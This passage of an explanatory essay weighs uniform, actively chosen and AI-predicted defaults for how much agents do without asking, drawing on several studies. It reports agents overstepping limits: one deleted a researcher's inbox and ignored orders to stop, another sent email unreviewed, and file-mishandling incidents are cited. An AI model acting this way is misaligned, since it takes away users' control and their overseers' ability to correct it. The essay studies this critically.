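# Personalized defaults that AI systems set about their own role

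## What a default about an AI's own role is, and who sets it

AI assistants now answer email, book travel and write software, and each one starts with a default about its own role, which is a rule for how much it may do before checking with the person it works for. Most developers write one default for all their users. A small body of research tries instead to predict how much each person wants to hand over, and uses that prediction as the default. The prediction may come from the AI system that will do the work or from another model that the same company sells.

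Consider an assistant with access to one person's inbox. It could start in any of these settings:

- It writes drafts and never sends them.
- It writes a reply and asks her before sending it.
- It sends routine replies unasked, such as confirming a meeting, and asks about the rest.
- It handles everything, and she looks at the sent folder if she cares to.

Products on the market in 2026 cover most of this range. Inbox Zero, an email assistant, saves its replies as drafts for the user to send. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can send email from a Gmail account. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude normally asks before it sends, replies or forwards, but in Auto mode it can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic adds that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want even fewer interruptions can set the Gmail tools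 to "Always allow", according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*.

The *delegate* is the AI system that carries out the task, here the email assistant. A *default* is what happens if the person makes no choice. Someone who connects Gmail to Claude and never opens the settings gets Anthropic's defaults, which Engadget reported were "Always allow" for tools that only read mail and "Needs approval" for tools that write or delete. The *choice architect* is whoever designs the conditions under which others choose, including the defaults. Under *active choosing* there is no preset option, so the assistant would show her the four settings on the first day and wait for an answer. A *personalized default* is one that a person or system chooses for her by predicting what she would choose. For example, an assistant might go through six months of her mail, conclude that she would like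 to stop handling meeting confirmations, and start her on the third setting, which she could still change.

After an AI has started work, it may issue a *permission prompt*, a request that a person approve an action before the AI takes it. Each answer covers one email, for example, and the AI asks again for the next. A *standing permission* lets the AI take a kind of action without asking again. Google's *Manage agent permissions*, a guide to the coding agent in its Android tools, lists "Allow" for a one-time task and "Always allow" for repeated work.

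Under any of these arrangements, the assistant can make two kinds of mistake. It commits an *over-delegation error* if it sends a reply that the user would have wanted to write, or at least read first, and an *under-delegation error* if it keeps asking her to approve routine meeting confirmations. The errors aren't equally serious, since a needless prompt takes a few seconds but nobody can reliably recall a sent email. People also weigh them differently. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude could send Gmail messages, some users welcomed it and others objected, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. One objector worried that an assistant might reveal one client's confidential material to another.

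A setting also differs from an instruction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox, and continued after being told to stop. The instruction to confirm existed only in the conversation, and no software outside the model enforced it.

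### Why the starting point matters

People tend to keep the defaults they are given. For example, most workers stay in a retirement plan when their employer enrols them automatically, but many never join when they have to sign up themselves. Behavioural economists usually give three reasons. Changing a setting takes effort, many people do not notice that there is a setting, and some treat the default as advice because they reasonably assume that the people who built the product know which option suits most users.

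All three apply to the inbox. The controls for Claude's Gmail tools are a few menus deep, a new user may not know that they exist, and she has little experience from which to judge how often an AI's replies go wrong. A personalized default may carry more weight as advice than an ordinary one, because it is presented as a judgement about her in particular. A person who leaves the setting alone therefore reveals little about what she wants.

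### Levels of autonomy

The four inbox settings are an informal version of a scale that researchers have tried to generalize. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A *collaborator* plans and carries out the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential. An *observer* can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

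Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers designed an agent to work without its user. They argue that this is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do, since a very capable agent can still consult its user at every step. An agent that does more by default therefore does so because somebody decided that it should, not simply because it has become more capable.

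A single level rarely describes a whole assistant, though. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that a person might be willing to let an AI manage her calendar but not send her email. The same person can be an observer for newsletters and an operator for letters to her landlord. A default about an AI's role is therefore a collection of settings, one for each kind of action, and predicting the default requires predicting all of them.

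How much of a task a person wants an AI to do is ambiguous. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each saw nine scenarios from a pool of 45 and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. In written answers, many wanted the AI to do a large share of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say, and the researchers conclude that execution, leadership and final authority are separate things to delegate. The coded answers support this conclusion less clearly. About 66% asked for help alongside the person and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task (an answer could count under both), but fewer than 9% explicitly reserved review, approval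 or the final decision. People may take their own veto for granted and not mention it, in which case a system that learned only from such statements would miss it.

### Three ways to set a default

The simplest way to set a default is for the maker to choose one for all users. Every agent product does this somewhere, if only because the software has to start in some state. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six permission modes for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They range from a manual mode, in which the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, to a mode that skips nearly all checks and that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. Anthropic chooses which mode a new session starts in until the user makes her own choice. An employer can also limit what the user can choose. Anthropic lets organizations permit Claude to search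 and summarize email while blocking it from sending any, and individual employees cannot override the restriction. Such a restriction is no longer a default, since a default leaves the person free to choose otherwise.

A second way is to have an *AI reviewer*, a model that decides in place of the person whether each of the delegate's actions may go ahead. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, touch systems it does not recognize, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, requests that would otherwise wait for a person can go to a separate reviewer agent, which rules on them and gives a reason. OpenAI says this changes who reviews the requests without giving Codex additional permissions.

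An AI reviewer checks whether an action is safe and within the user's request, but not whether she prefers to handle that kind of task herself. It can easily be mistaken for a personalized default because it takes account of what she has said in the session. Suppose she tells the assistant to clear her inbox, and one of the messages is from a friend whose father has died. The reviewer has little reason to stop a polite reply of condolence, which would destroy nothing, leak nothing, and arguably fall within the request. But she might be appalled to find that the assistant had sent it.

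The third way is to learn one person's standing preference from her history, which is a personalized default in the strict sense. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that does this for data permissions. A language model acts as a permission assistant and predicts a person's decisions from those she has already made. Because any one person's record is short, the system also draws on users with similar records, a technique called collaborative filtering. The data came from 203 people in the United States, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), a later project that reuses them. Participants imagined training a personal assistant in the year 2049 and said whether it could pass a given piece of data to a given app: yes always, yes but ask next time, no but ask next time, or no never. The first and last answers set lasting rules,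 while the middle two have the assistant ask again, so the scale measures both what a person would permit and how much she wants to be asked. Because the assistant was imaginary, the answers don't show how a real one's mistakes would have affected them.

*Deep Personalization* (November 2026), a prototype desktop assistant, comes closer to the inbox case. It watches one user's behaviour, writes detailed rules about particular situations into a memory, and then has a model condense those rules into a short account of what she is trying to do and when or how she wants help. The instructions for that last step sensibly warn against treating a recurring application or task as a preference. For example, a user may open her email forty times a day without wanting the assistant to take it over.

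As of late 2026, the first two ways are in wide use. Maker-set defaults are universal, and some major products now use AI reviewers by default, where they were once optional. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this change for most paid plans in August, and an October update extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. For many subscribers, then, another default can now override the rule that Claude asks before sending an email.

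Learned defaults remain mostly prototypes. Yan reports that current agent systems commonly settle permissions through user approval of each action, review by a model, or reusable rules that users write in advance, which are standing instructions and involve no prediction. Yan mentions prediction from past decisions only among research proposals. The line between prototypes and products is not sharp, however. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "delegation assistants", which act on a user's behalf from a model of her preferences and aim, among other things, to match an agent's initiative to her habits. It also points to commercial products, Glean and Mem, that carry a user's history from one task to the next. Products that use this kind of memory to decide how much the AI should do unasked are still rare.

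### When the agent decides

Warp makes a terminal program with a built-in coding agent, whose permission settings don't fit neatly into any of the three ways. For each type of action, users can choose "Always ask", "Always allow" or "Agent Decides". According to Warp's *Profiles & Permissions*, "Agent Decides" means the agent acts alone when it is confident and asks for approval when it is uncertain. Warp's command-line product defaults to this setting for shell commands, file edits, file reads and calls to outside tools.

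Every file edit still brings up a prompt, and commands on a built-in list of risky ones, including those that delete files or download from the network, need approval however confident the agent is. Otherwise, the agent judges when the user should have a say. Its confidence is about the step itself, such as how complex or risky a command is, so it can be confident about a step the user wanted to take herself. Users can also ask the agent to change its own permissions, and it will edit the settings file for them. Anthropic doesn't allow the equivalent in Claude Code, where users cannot switch permission mode by asking Claude in the chat.

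"Agent Decides" is a clear example of a *self-set default*, which is a default about how much an AI does unasked, set by that AI or by another model from the same provider. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is an example of the second kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described it at launch as a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". One model proposes actions and a separate model reviews them, but Anthropic trains and sells both.

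Neither product yet builds a lasting estimate of how much each user wants to delegate. If one did, the system estimating how much of her email a user wants to delegate could be the same system that would handle it, or a related one, and its maker may earn more the more she delegates. She might not be able to tell from the setting whether the estimate was honest or self-serving. Over months the setting might also *drift*, meaning that it moves toward more delegation for reasons other than her considered wishes. Because a default takes effect when she does nothing, she would have no particular reason to notice.

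## The case for predicting each person's preference

Legal scholars developed the argument for personalized defaults in the early 2010s, before AI agents existed in their current form. They were thinking about pensions, insurance and consumer contracts, where someone has to decide what happens to the many people who never fill in the form. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who had recently run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gave the argument its usual form.

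### The costs of deciding and the costs of error

Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compared one default for everybody with active choosing and with defaults tailored to the individual. He thought nobody could rank the three in the abstract, because each imposes a different mix of two burdens. One is the time and effort people spend on a choice, including learning enough to make it. The other is the loss to people who end up with something they would not have picked with good information.

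A single default takes users almost no effort and works well when they all want much the same thing. When they differ, many get the wrong setting and keep it. Active choosing handles differences well and protects people from a choice architect who is ignorant or self-interested. But it takes everyone's time, and Sunstein points out that it can also increase errors, since people answering many technical questions about an unfamiliar product may choose worse than a competent designer would. An accurate personalized default gives different people different settings without requiring them to choose. Sunstein compares this to a marriage or a close friendship, in which people order for each other in restaurants and plan holidays without checking every detail.

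He called personalized defaults "the wave of the future", although most people he surveyed for *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) rejected a program that would predict what they wanted and buy it for them. In the 2012 draft he credited personalized defaults with "almost all" of the advantages of active choosing, but in the later *Deciding by Default* he weakened this to "most (not all)". One advantage they lack is learning, because people whose settings are chosen for them get no practice at choosing.

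At a University of Pennsylvania seminar, Sunstein concluded that personalized defaults may well be right if choice architects are informed, capable and trustworthy, according to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*. An email assistant is informed if it has enough of a user's history to predict her preference, which it won't have on her first day. It is capable if it can turn that history into an accurate setting, and trustworthy if it chooses the setting for her benefit.

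He relied mainly on competition to keep companies trustworthy and on democratic checks for governments, along with everyone's freedom to opt out. He admitted that competition works poorly on terms that customers don't see. His own experience suggests that opting out can work poorly too. After his credit card company gave him three free months of several magazines, he kept paying for them for years, though he disliked them, until a looming pay cut made him cancel. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he applied similar ideas to AI systems that help consumers choose, and warned that self-interested actors might use such systems to exploit people's biases. The best-known advocate of personalized defaults therefore does not defend them for every choice architect, and a company that profits from delegation would have to show that it meets his third condition.

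### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people use the same email assistant. Sixty want it to confirm meetings without being asked, and forty would rather confirm meetings themselves. Suppose also that living with the wrong default causes a person five times as much lost time and annoyance as answering a question.

| Method | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm meetings for everyone | 40 people with the wrong default × 5 | 200 |
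| Ask everyone | 100 questions × 1 | 100 |
| Predict, and be right 85% of the time | 15 people with the wrong default × 5 | 75 |

Confirming for everyone is the better single default, since confirming for nobody would disappoint sixty people and cost 300. Prediction beats asking here if it is right more than 80% of the time, but whether real predictors are that accurate has to be measured. The advantage also depends on the cost of a wrong default staying low. If each one cost 20 instead of 5, the same predictor would cost 300, while asking would still cost 100.

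The same reasoning gives a rule for a single decision about a single person. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the assistant to go ahead, *c* the cost of asking her, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead when she did not want it to. Asking costs *c* every time. Acting unasked costs nothing when the assistant is right and *L* when it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − *p*)*L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

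(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *c* at 1 and *L* at 5, the assistant should act unasked only if it is more than 80% sure. That threshold rises to 95% when *L* is 20 and to 99% when *L* is 100. If a mistake is less bad than a question, the threshold falls below zero and asking is never worthwhile.

Applied person by person, the rule does better than either predicting for everyone or asking everyone. Suppose the predictor's 85% accuracy is an average over sixty people whose wishes it predicts correctly 95% of the time and forty for whom it is right only 70% of the time. If each question counts as a burden of 1 and each error as 5, asking the forty adds 40 and the three expected errors among the sixty add 15. The total is 55, compared with 75 for predicting for everyone and 100 for asking everyone. This saving depends on the predictor's confidence matching its accuracy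 for each person. If it reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right 70% of the time, the assistant will act where it should have asked.

The assistant can also leave the task alone without asking. If she did want help, this is an under-delegation error with a loss of *U*, so holding back is better than asking when *pU* is less than *c*. If *U* is also 5, the assistant should hold back below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above that. Software has worked this way since the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on that probability and the expected benefits and harms. *L* was small because a wrong guess only left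 her with a window to close, but it is much larger for an assistant that sends the email.

The rule assumes that asking produces the right answer. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, perhaps because she approves prompts out of habit, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *qL* and the bar drops to 1 − *q* − *c*/*L*. With *L* at 20, a wrong answer one time in twenty lowers it from 95% to 90%. An uncomfortable consequence is that the case for not prompting people looks better when they answer prompts less carefully.

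### Higher stakes, higher bar

Some recent proposals for controlling agents have the same structure. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must hand the matter to a person or stop if an action falls outside. In the probabilistic version, every action has a severity score, and the agent may act only if it is sufficiently confident that it has understood the request, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted procedure and has the authority to act. The required confidence never falls as severity rises. The paper does not specify how fast it should rise, but 1 − *c*/*L* is one possible answer, with *L* as the measure of severity.

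The main example is an employee whose meeting has moved. The agent may rebook her flight without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can also hold a fare and draft a notification, but it needs approval to buy an international ticket. These limits come from a company's travel policy, so the agent, like an AI reviewer, checks whether an action is authorized, not whether the traveller wants it.

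Armesto and Kolb also show that checking actions one at a time is not enough. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid her to approve one she drafted. The threshold rule has a similar limit. An agent that is 95% sure of each of twenty steps has only about a 36% chance of getting all twenty right, if the errors are independent. When one wrong step would spoil the task, the agent should apply the threshold to the whole task. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and Armesto and Kolb are executives at a company that builds systems of this kind.

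### Why agents strengthen the case

A pension plan needs one decision every few years, while an agent working through an inbox or a codebase could ask its user a question every few seconds or minutes. Answering 200 questions a day at ten seconds each would take a user more than half an hour and remove much of the benefit of delegating. Armesto and Kolb describe an agent that refers everything to a person as "safe but unusable".

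However, a larger number of decisions does not by itself favor predicting over asking. Two hundred decisions mean two hundred chances to be wrong as well as two hundred questions, so the comparison is unchanged if each error does the same harm and each question takes the same effort. Agents' work favors prediction for other reasons. Many of the decisions are small, so *L* is low and a prediction can be less accurate and still be better than asking. Each decision can also add to the record from which a system predicts the next one.

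Each question probably also becomes more of a burden as the number of questions grows. *Value of Information* (2026) has an agent ask only when the expected gain exceeds the burden of communicating, but it treats that burden as the same for every question. A person's attention is limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one person, so a question about one task takes time she could have spent on another. The agent can keep working while it waits, which makes asking less of a burden. Timing matters too, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research measuring how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption.

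There is some experimental evidence that an agent can do better while asking fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did around 6% better than an assistant that always asked.

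The users in these tests were simulated by a language model, and the questions were about how to do a task the user had already handed over. The results therefore support selective asking, but they provide little evidence about whether a system can predict which tasks a person wants to hand over in the first place. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit, which favours prediction for drafts and other work that is easy to undo. Ordinary reasoning models that decided for themselves when to ask generally asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, but they didn't get better at judging which questions were worth asking. Developers therefore probably can't rely on an agent to find the right balance between asking and predicting on its own.

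A standing permission also spares the user repeated questions, so predicting her preference is better only when that preference depends on details that a simple rule leaves out. For example, she may be glad to have the assistant confirm a call with a supplier but want to answer her manager herself.

### Whose choices to learn from

In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject, Doerfler called Sunstein "correct but far too cautious". Sunstein preferred active choosing where people benefit from trying new things, and where choosing for oneself matters in its own right, as in voting. Doerfler replied that a designer can build variety into a prediction, for example by making two percent of a person's films contemporary Scandinavian ones. An email assistant could similarly hand an occasional routine reply back to its user, which would keep her in practice and test whether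 she still wanted the help.

Doerfler also replied that real choosing is much less thoughtful than the ideal. Voters often go by party or likability, and a person faced with thousands of films picks a James Bond film. He argued that Sunstein was comparing personalized defaults with a kind of deliberation that overloaded people seldom manage. This is a fair criticism of active choosing, but it also applies to prediction, because a system that learns from careless choices will reproduce them.

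In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Porat and Strahilevitz suggested a way around that problem. The United States would pay one million residents to act as "guinea pigs" for everyone else, giving them full information about the terms of various contracts and plenty of time to choose. Each of the other 314 million Americans would then start with the terms chosen by the guinea pigs who most resembled them in personality, circumstances and past behaviour. A cheaper version would use a questionnaire. Under either version, people could see and change the profile the system had built for them. An AI company could borrow the idea by paying a sample of users to carefully review a month of an assistant's actions and mark the ones they would have wanted to handle themselves.

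Porat and Strahilevitz suggested that if a lease doesn't mention the flat's condition, a court might consider whether the tenant usually stays in good hotels or gives up quality to save money, and read the lease accordingly. They answered the objection that this judges people by statistics by arguing that every default does so, and that a personalized one merely uses better statistics.

Porat and Strahilevitz found it harder to answer the objection about adaptive preferences, the preferences people form by adjusting to pressure or a lack of options. Most American women take their husband's surname, so a default based on sex alone would change a wife's name at marriage and leave her husband's unchanged. Porat and Strahilevitz rejected that default because it could entrench a sexist convention. They were more open to one that also used education, age at marriage and shopping habits, since some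 women would then keep their names by default and some men might even change theirs. Such a default would stereotype people less, but it does little about adaptive preferences, because a more accurate model also reproduces more accurately the preferences people formed under pressure. An employee who delegates her writing because her manager expects it would get a default set as if she liked delegating.

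Another objection is that people change, so the best default for a person might differ from year to year or even hour to hour, as Sunstein had suggested. Porat and Strahilevitz doubted this because such choices depend partly on personality, which is fairly stable in adults. They cited a study that followed people from age 33 to 42 and found average correlations between earlier and later traits of 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women, though they acknowledged much lower figures over several decades. They would let anyone who did change, after a divorce or a bankruptcy for example, reject her profile and ask for the ordinary default, and they were even willing to leave personalization off until a person turned it on.

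However, the stability of personality is only weak evidence that people's preferences about delegation are stable. How much a person wants to delegate depends on how good the assistant is as well as on her personality, and assistants change much faster than people do. If she refused to delegate a task in early 2025, that may reflect the mistakes of a model she no longer uses.

Porat and Strahilevitz also accepted that some defaults should stay the same for everyone. Where one kind of error is much worse than the other, they wrote, society may prefer to have some people pay for a warranty they don't want rather than have others lose one they badly need. Everyone would then keep the protection unless they explicitly gave it up, whatever their data suggested. For an AI assistant, this would most naturally apply to actions such as moving money or accepting a contract, where *L* is so large that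 few predictions could meet the threshold.

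## The case for asking people or using one cautious default

When Sunstein weighs the options, he counts every question as a burden on the user. Defenders of active choosing agree that questions take time but argue that answering them also does the user some good. A company could instead give everyone the same cautious default, such as an email assistant that drafts replies but never sends them without approval. The main argument for this is that outsiders can easily check what the company has chosen.

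### What people gain by choosing

An AI system can't predict a preference that the user hasn't formed. Someone who has never had an assistant may not know whether she minds it replying to her sister for her, and she may find out only by having to decide. Sunstein himself thought that the value of learning and developing one's own preferences could justify active choosing, even for people who would rather not choose. Deciding about one message also helps her decide about later ones, so the net burden of a question is less than the time she spends answering it. This benefit is probably largest in the first weeks, when the system has the least history to predict from.

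Choosing also keeps responsibility with the user. If she lets the assistant send routine replies and one offends a client, she knows that she allowed it and which setting to change. If a model inferred the setting from her history, she may not know that the setting exists, and the company can cite her past behaviour as the reason for it. Companies can also abuse active choosing by showing people a confusing menu on the first day and later blaming them for what they picked. The user is meaningfully responsible only if she understood the options.

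Finally, active choosing requires less trust in the choice architect. A company that earns more when people delegate more has a reason to overstate its predictions of how much users want to delegate, and a user who does nothing accepts the resulting default. Without a preset option, no setting takes effect until the user chooses it. The company still writes the menu, however, and could leave out the drafts-only setting or give it an unappealing name.

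Most respondents to Sunstein's survey rejected automatic buying, which he called "predictive shopping", and this is some evidence that people prefer to choose. But the survey is more than a decade old, and spending a person's money is more serious than changing a setting that she can change back. The result is more relevant to an assistant that sends email based on a prediction than to one that only drafts it.

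Sunstein also regarded compulsory active choosing as a form of paternalism, because it overrides the wishes of people who want someone else to decide. People sometimes want this when they are short of attention or realize how little they know about a subject, and they may pay for it. One remedy is to add a "choose for me" option, which would give users a personalized default at their own request.

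### A default that anyone can check

A journalist or regulator can check a uniform default by opening a new account. If the assistant asks before sending, it does the same for every new user, and if the company loosens the rule, it does so for everyone at once. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most paid Claude Code plans, anyone who disagreed could criticize a single public decision. If the company had instead moved each subscriber to auto mode when a model judged her ready, nobody could have told from one account whether those judgements were fair. An outsider would have needed many users' settings and an independent measure of what each user wanted.

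A uniform default also keeps a company from tailoring each person's setting to its own advantage. A model that predicts which setting a user wants could probably also predict which setting she would put up with. The company could then give the loosest settings to the people least likely to check them. With one default for everyone, the company can still choose a setting that serves itself, but its most attentive customers get that setting too.

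The default should be cautious because users notice more easily when an assistant asks too often than when it acts too often. Each prompt reminds the user that she might want to change the default, while the only trace of an action she didn't want may be in a sent folder she doesn't read.

Because a single default serves people badly when they differ, the case for it is strongest for actions that nearly everyone wants to approve.

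### Sending without asking

Sending email may be one such action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. They had it find a tuition deadline, draft and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their answers also varied much less for the email, so a rule of always asking before sending would have suited almost all of them. Predicting each person's preference would have been more useful for the other tasks.

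All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorization even though its work was acceptable. One student said the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but thought it risky to let it send an email unchecked. Similarly, in the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

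The researchers conclude that the regret came from the agent exceeding what the students had authorized, not from bad output. But output quality may have contributed, because the email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. The agent also didn't clearly exceed its instructions, which were to draft and send the email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The students seem to have felt that telling the agent to send an email didn't mean they had approved the specific email it wrote.

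The stakes alone don't explain the result. The researchers considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, yet it produced the least demand for approval, probably because the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. A cautious default might depend on whether an action reaches other people and is hard to undo. But the email task differed from the others in several ways, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The sample was also small and came from one university, and the study used only one agent. It can't show how common the reaction is among other people, or whether it would fade after the agent had sent many good emails.

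### Why one dial is not enough

Many products present autonomy as a single setting that ranges from manual to automatic. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggests that this omits something people care about. Each of the 289 respondents rated one task from each of nine areas of life. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 15% of the 2,601 ratings, and none of it in 16%. The researchers then estimated how various attitudes related to the amount of automation people wanted, measured from 0 to 4, while holding the other factors constant.

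| Factor | Difference in automation wanted |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to lead | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected financial savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| Privacy concern | No clear relationship |
| Belief that the task needs collaboration | No clear relationship |

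People who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted about as much automation as other people did, other things being equal. This is the most relevant result for the dial, because these people should have wanted less automation if automation and human involvement were opposite ends of one scale. In about a quarter of the written answers that the researchers could classify, people wanted the AI both to carry out the task and to work alongside them. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any of them. Another wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

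Neither request matches a setting on the dial. A halfway setting might produce an assistant that writes half of a user's emails, or one that writes all of them and sends half without approval. A user might instead want an assistant to write every reply and decide which messages are urgent, while she comments on some drafts and approves everything that goes out.

This strengthens the case for a uniform default. The default can let the assistant do a lot of work but require it to ask before acting on someone's behalf. For example, it could draft every message but send one only when asked. People who want a lot of help then give up much less than they would under a default that was cautious about everything.

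Few of the written answers explicitly asked for a veto, so they don't show that most people want this arrangement. Nearly all the students, who had just watched an agent send an email, wanted agents to get their approval. This fits the idea that people take their veto for granted until an agent acts without asking. The survey described hypothetical tasks to people who mostly liked AI and used it often, and they may answer differently after living with an agent's mistakes.

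The factors in the table also matter for active choosing. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation. They may have learned what they wanted by trying it, although people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried it. The desire for automation was also strongly related to trust, which suggests that preferences may change as people see how an agent performs. If so, a choice made on the first day would need revisiting, and so would a prediction based on the first few months.

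### Asking less often

The main objection to both active choosing and cautious defaults is that constant asking wears out people's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically. The researchers explain that some users turn off all prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The reports show how a default that asks too much can drive people to the least cautious setting available. They don't measure how often users turn off prompts or how often that ends badly, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

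Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can review them, so she falls back on quick judgements. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. If the developer treats her hasty approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. Part of this argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared to intervene when intervention matters most.

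Much of the support for this position paper comes from research on older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. It gives a reason not to prompt people at every step, but it doesn't support leaving them out, since a person who makes no decisions gets no practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving a person's attention for decisions that need her judgement, letting her review related actions together, and having her regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

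Defenders of asking can therefore answer that an agent should ask rarely, about plans and kinds of action instead of single steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several actions may carry out one decision the user has already approved, so the agent needs to ask again only before going beyond that decision. Some products already work similarly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for its plan and another for the finished code. Permitted steps can still combine into a forbidden result, as with the employee who drafts and approves the same payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that link each action to earlier ones and show their combined consequences.

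There is some evidence that a few well-placed checks during a task work better than one at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks to minimize expected total task time, including the time spent finding a mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo later steps. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. The test did not include checking every step, although one participant in an earlier interview said of that approach, "I'd rather do it myself". The checks were meant to catch the agent's errors, so they should become less frequent as agents become more reliable, but people's wish to approve what goes out in their name might not weaken at the same rate.

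Asking about kinds of action has done less well. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an AI reviewer. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. They also blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving each action individually, and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer.

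Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 after the person approved a prompt and only 15 because she had chosen "allow". Standing rules can reduce prompting only if people are willing to commit in advance, and the broad categories may have discouraged them. "Sending or publishing information" covers both a meeting confirmation and a letter to a landlord, and a person who wants to treat them differently has little choice but to pick "ask". Narrower categories might produce more decisive answers, but each one adds a question to answer at the start.

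## The case for separating the predictor from the AI that does the work

Few people in Yan's experiment would commit to a rule in advance, and constant prompts wear people out, so prediction remains attractive. A third position is that prediction is acceptable as long as the AI that does the work doesn't make it. For example, one system should estimate how much of her email a user wants to hand over, and a different one should handle the email. Ideally, the system that makes the estimate should also not belong to anyone who gains from a high one.

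The objection doesn't depend on bad motives, because a conflict of interest exists if something other than the user's wishes makes over-delegation errors more likely than under-delegation errors.

### Where a bias could come from

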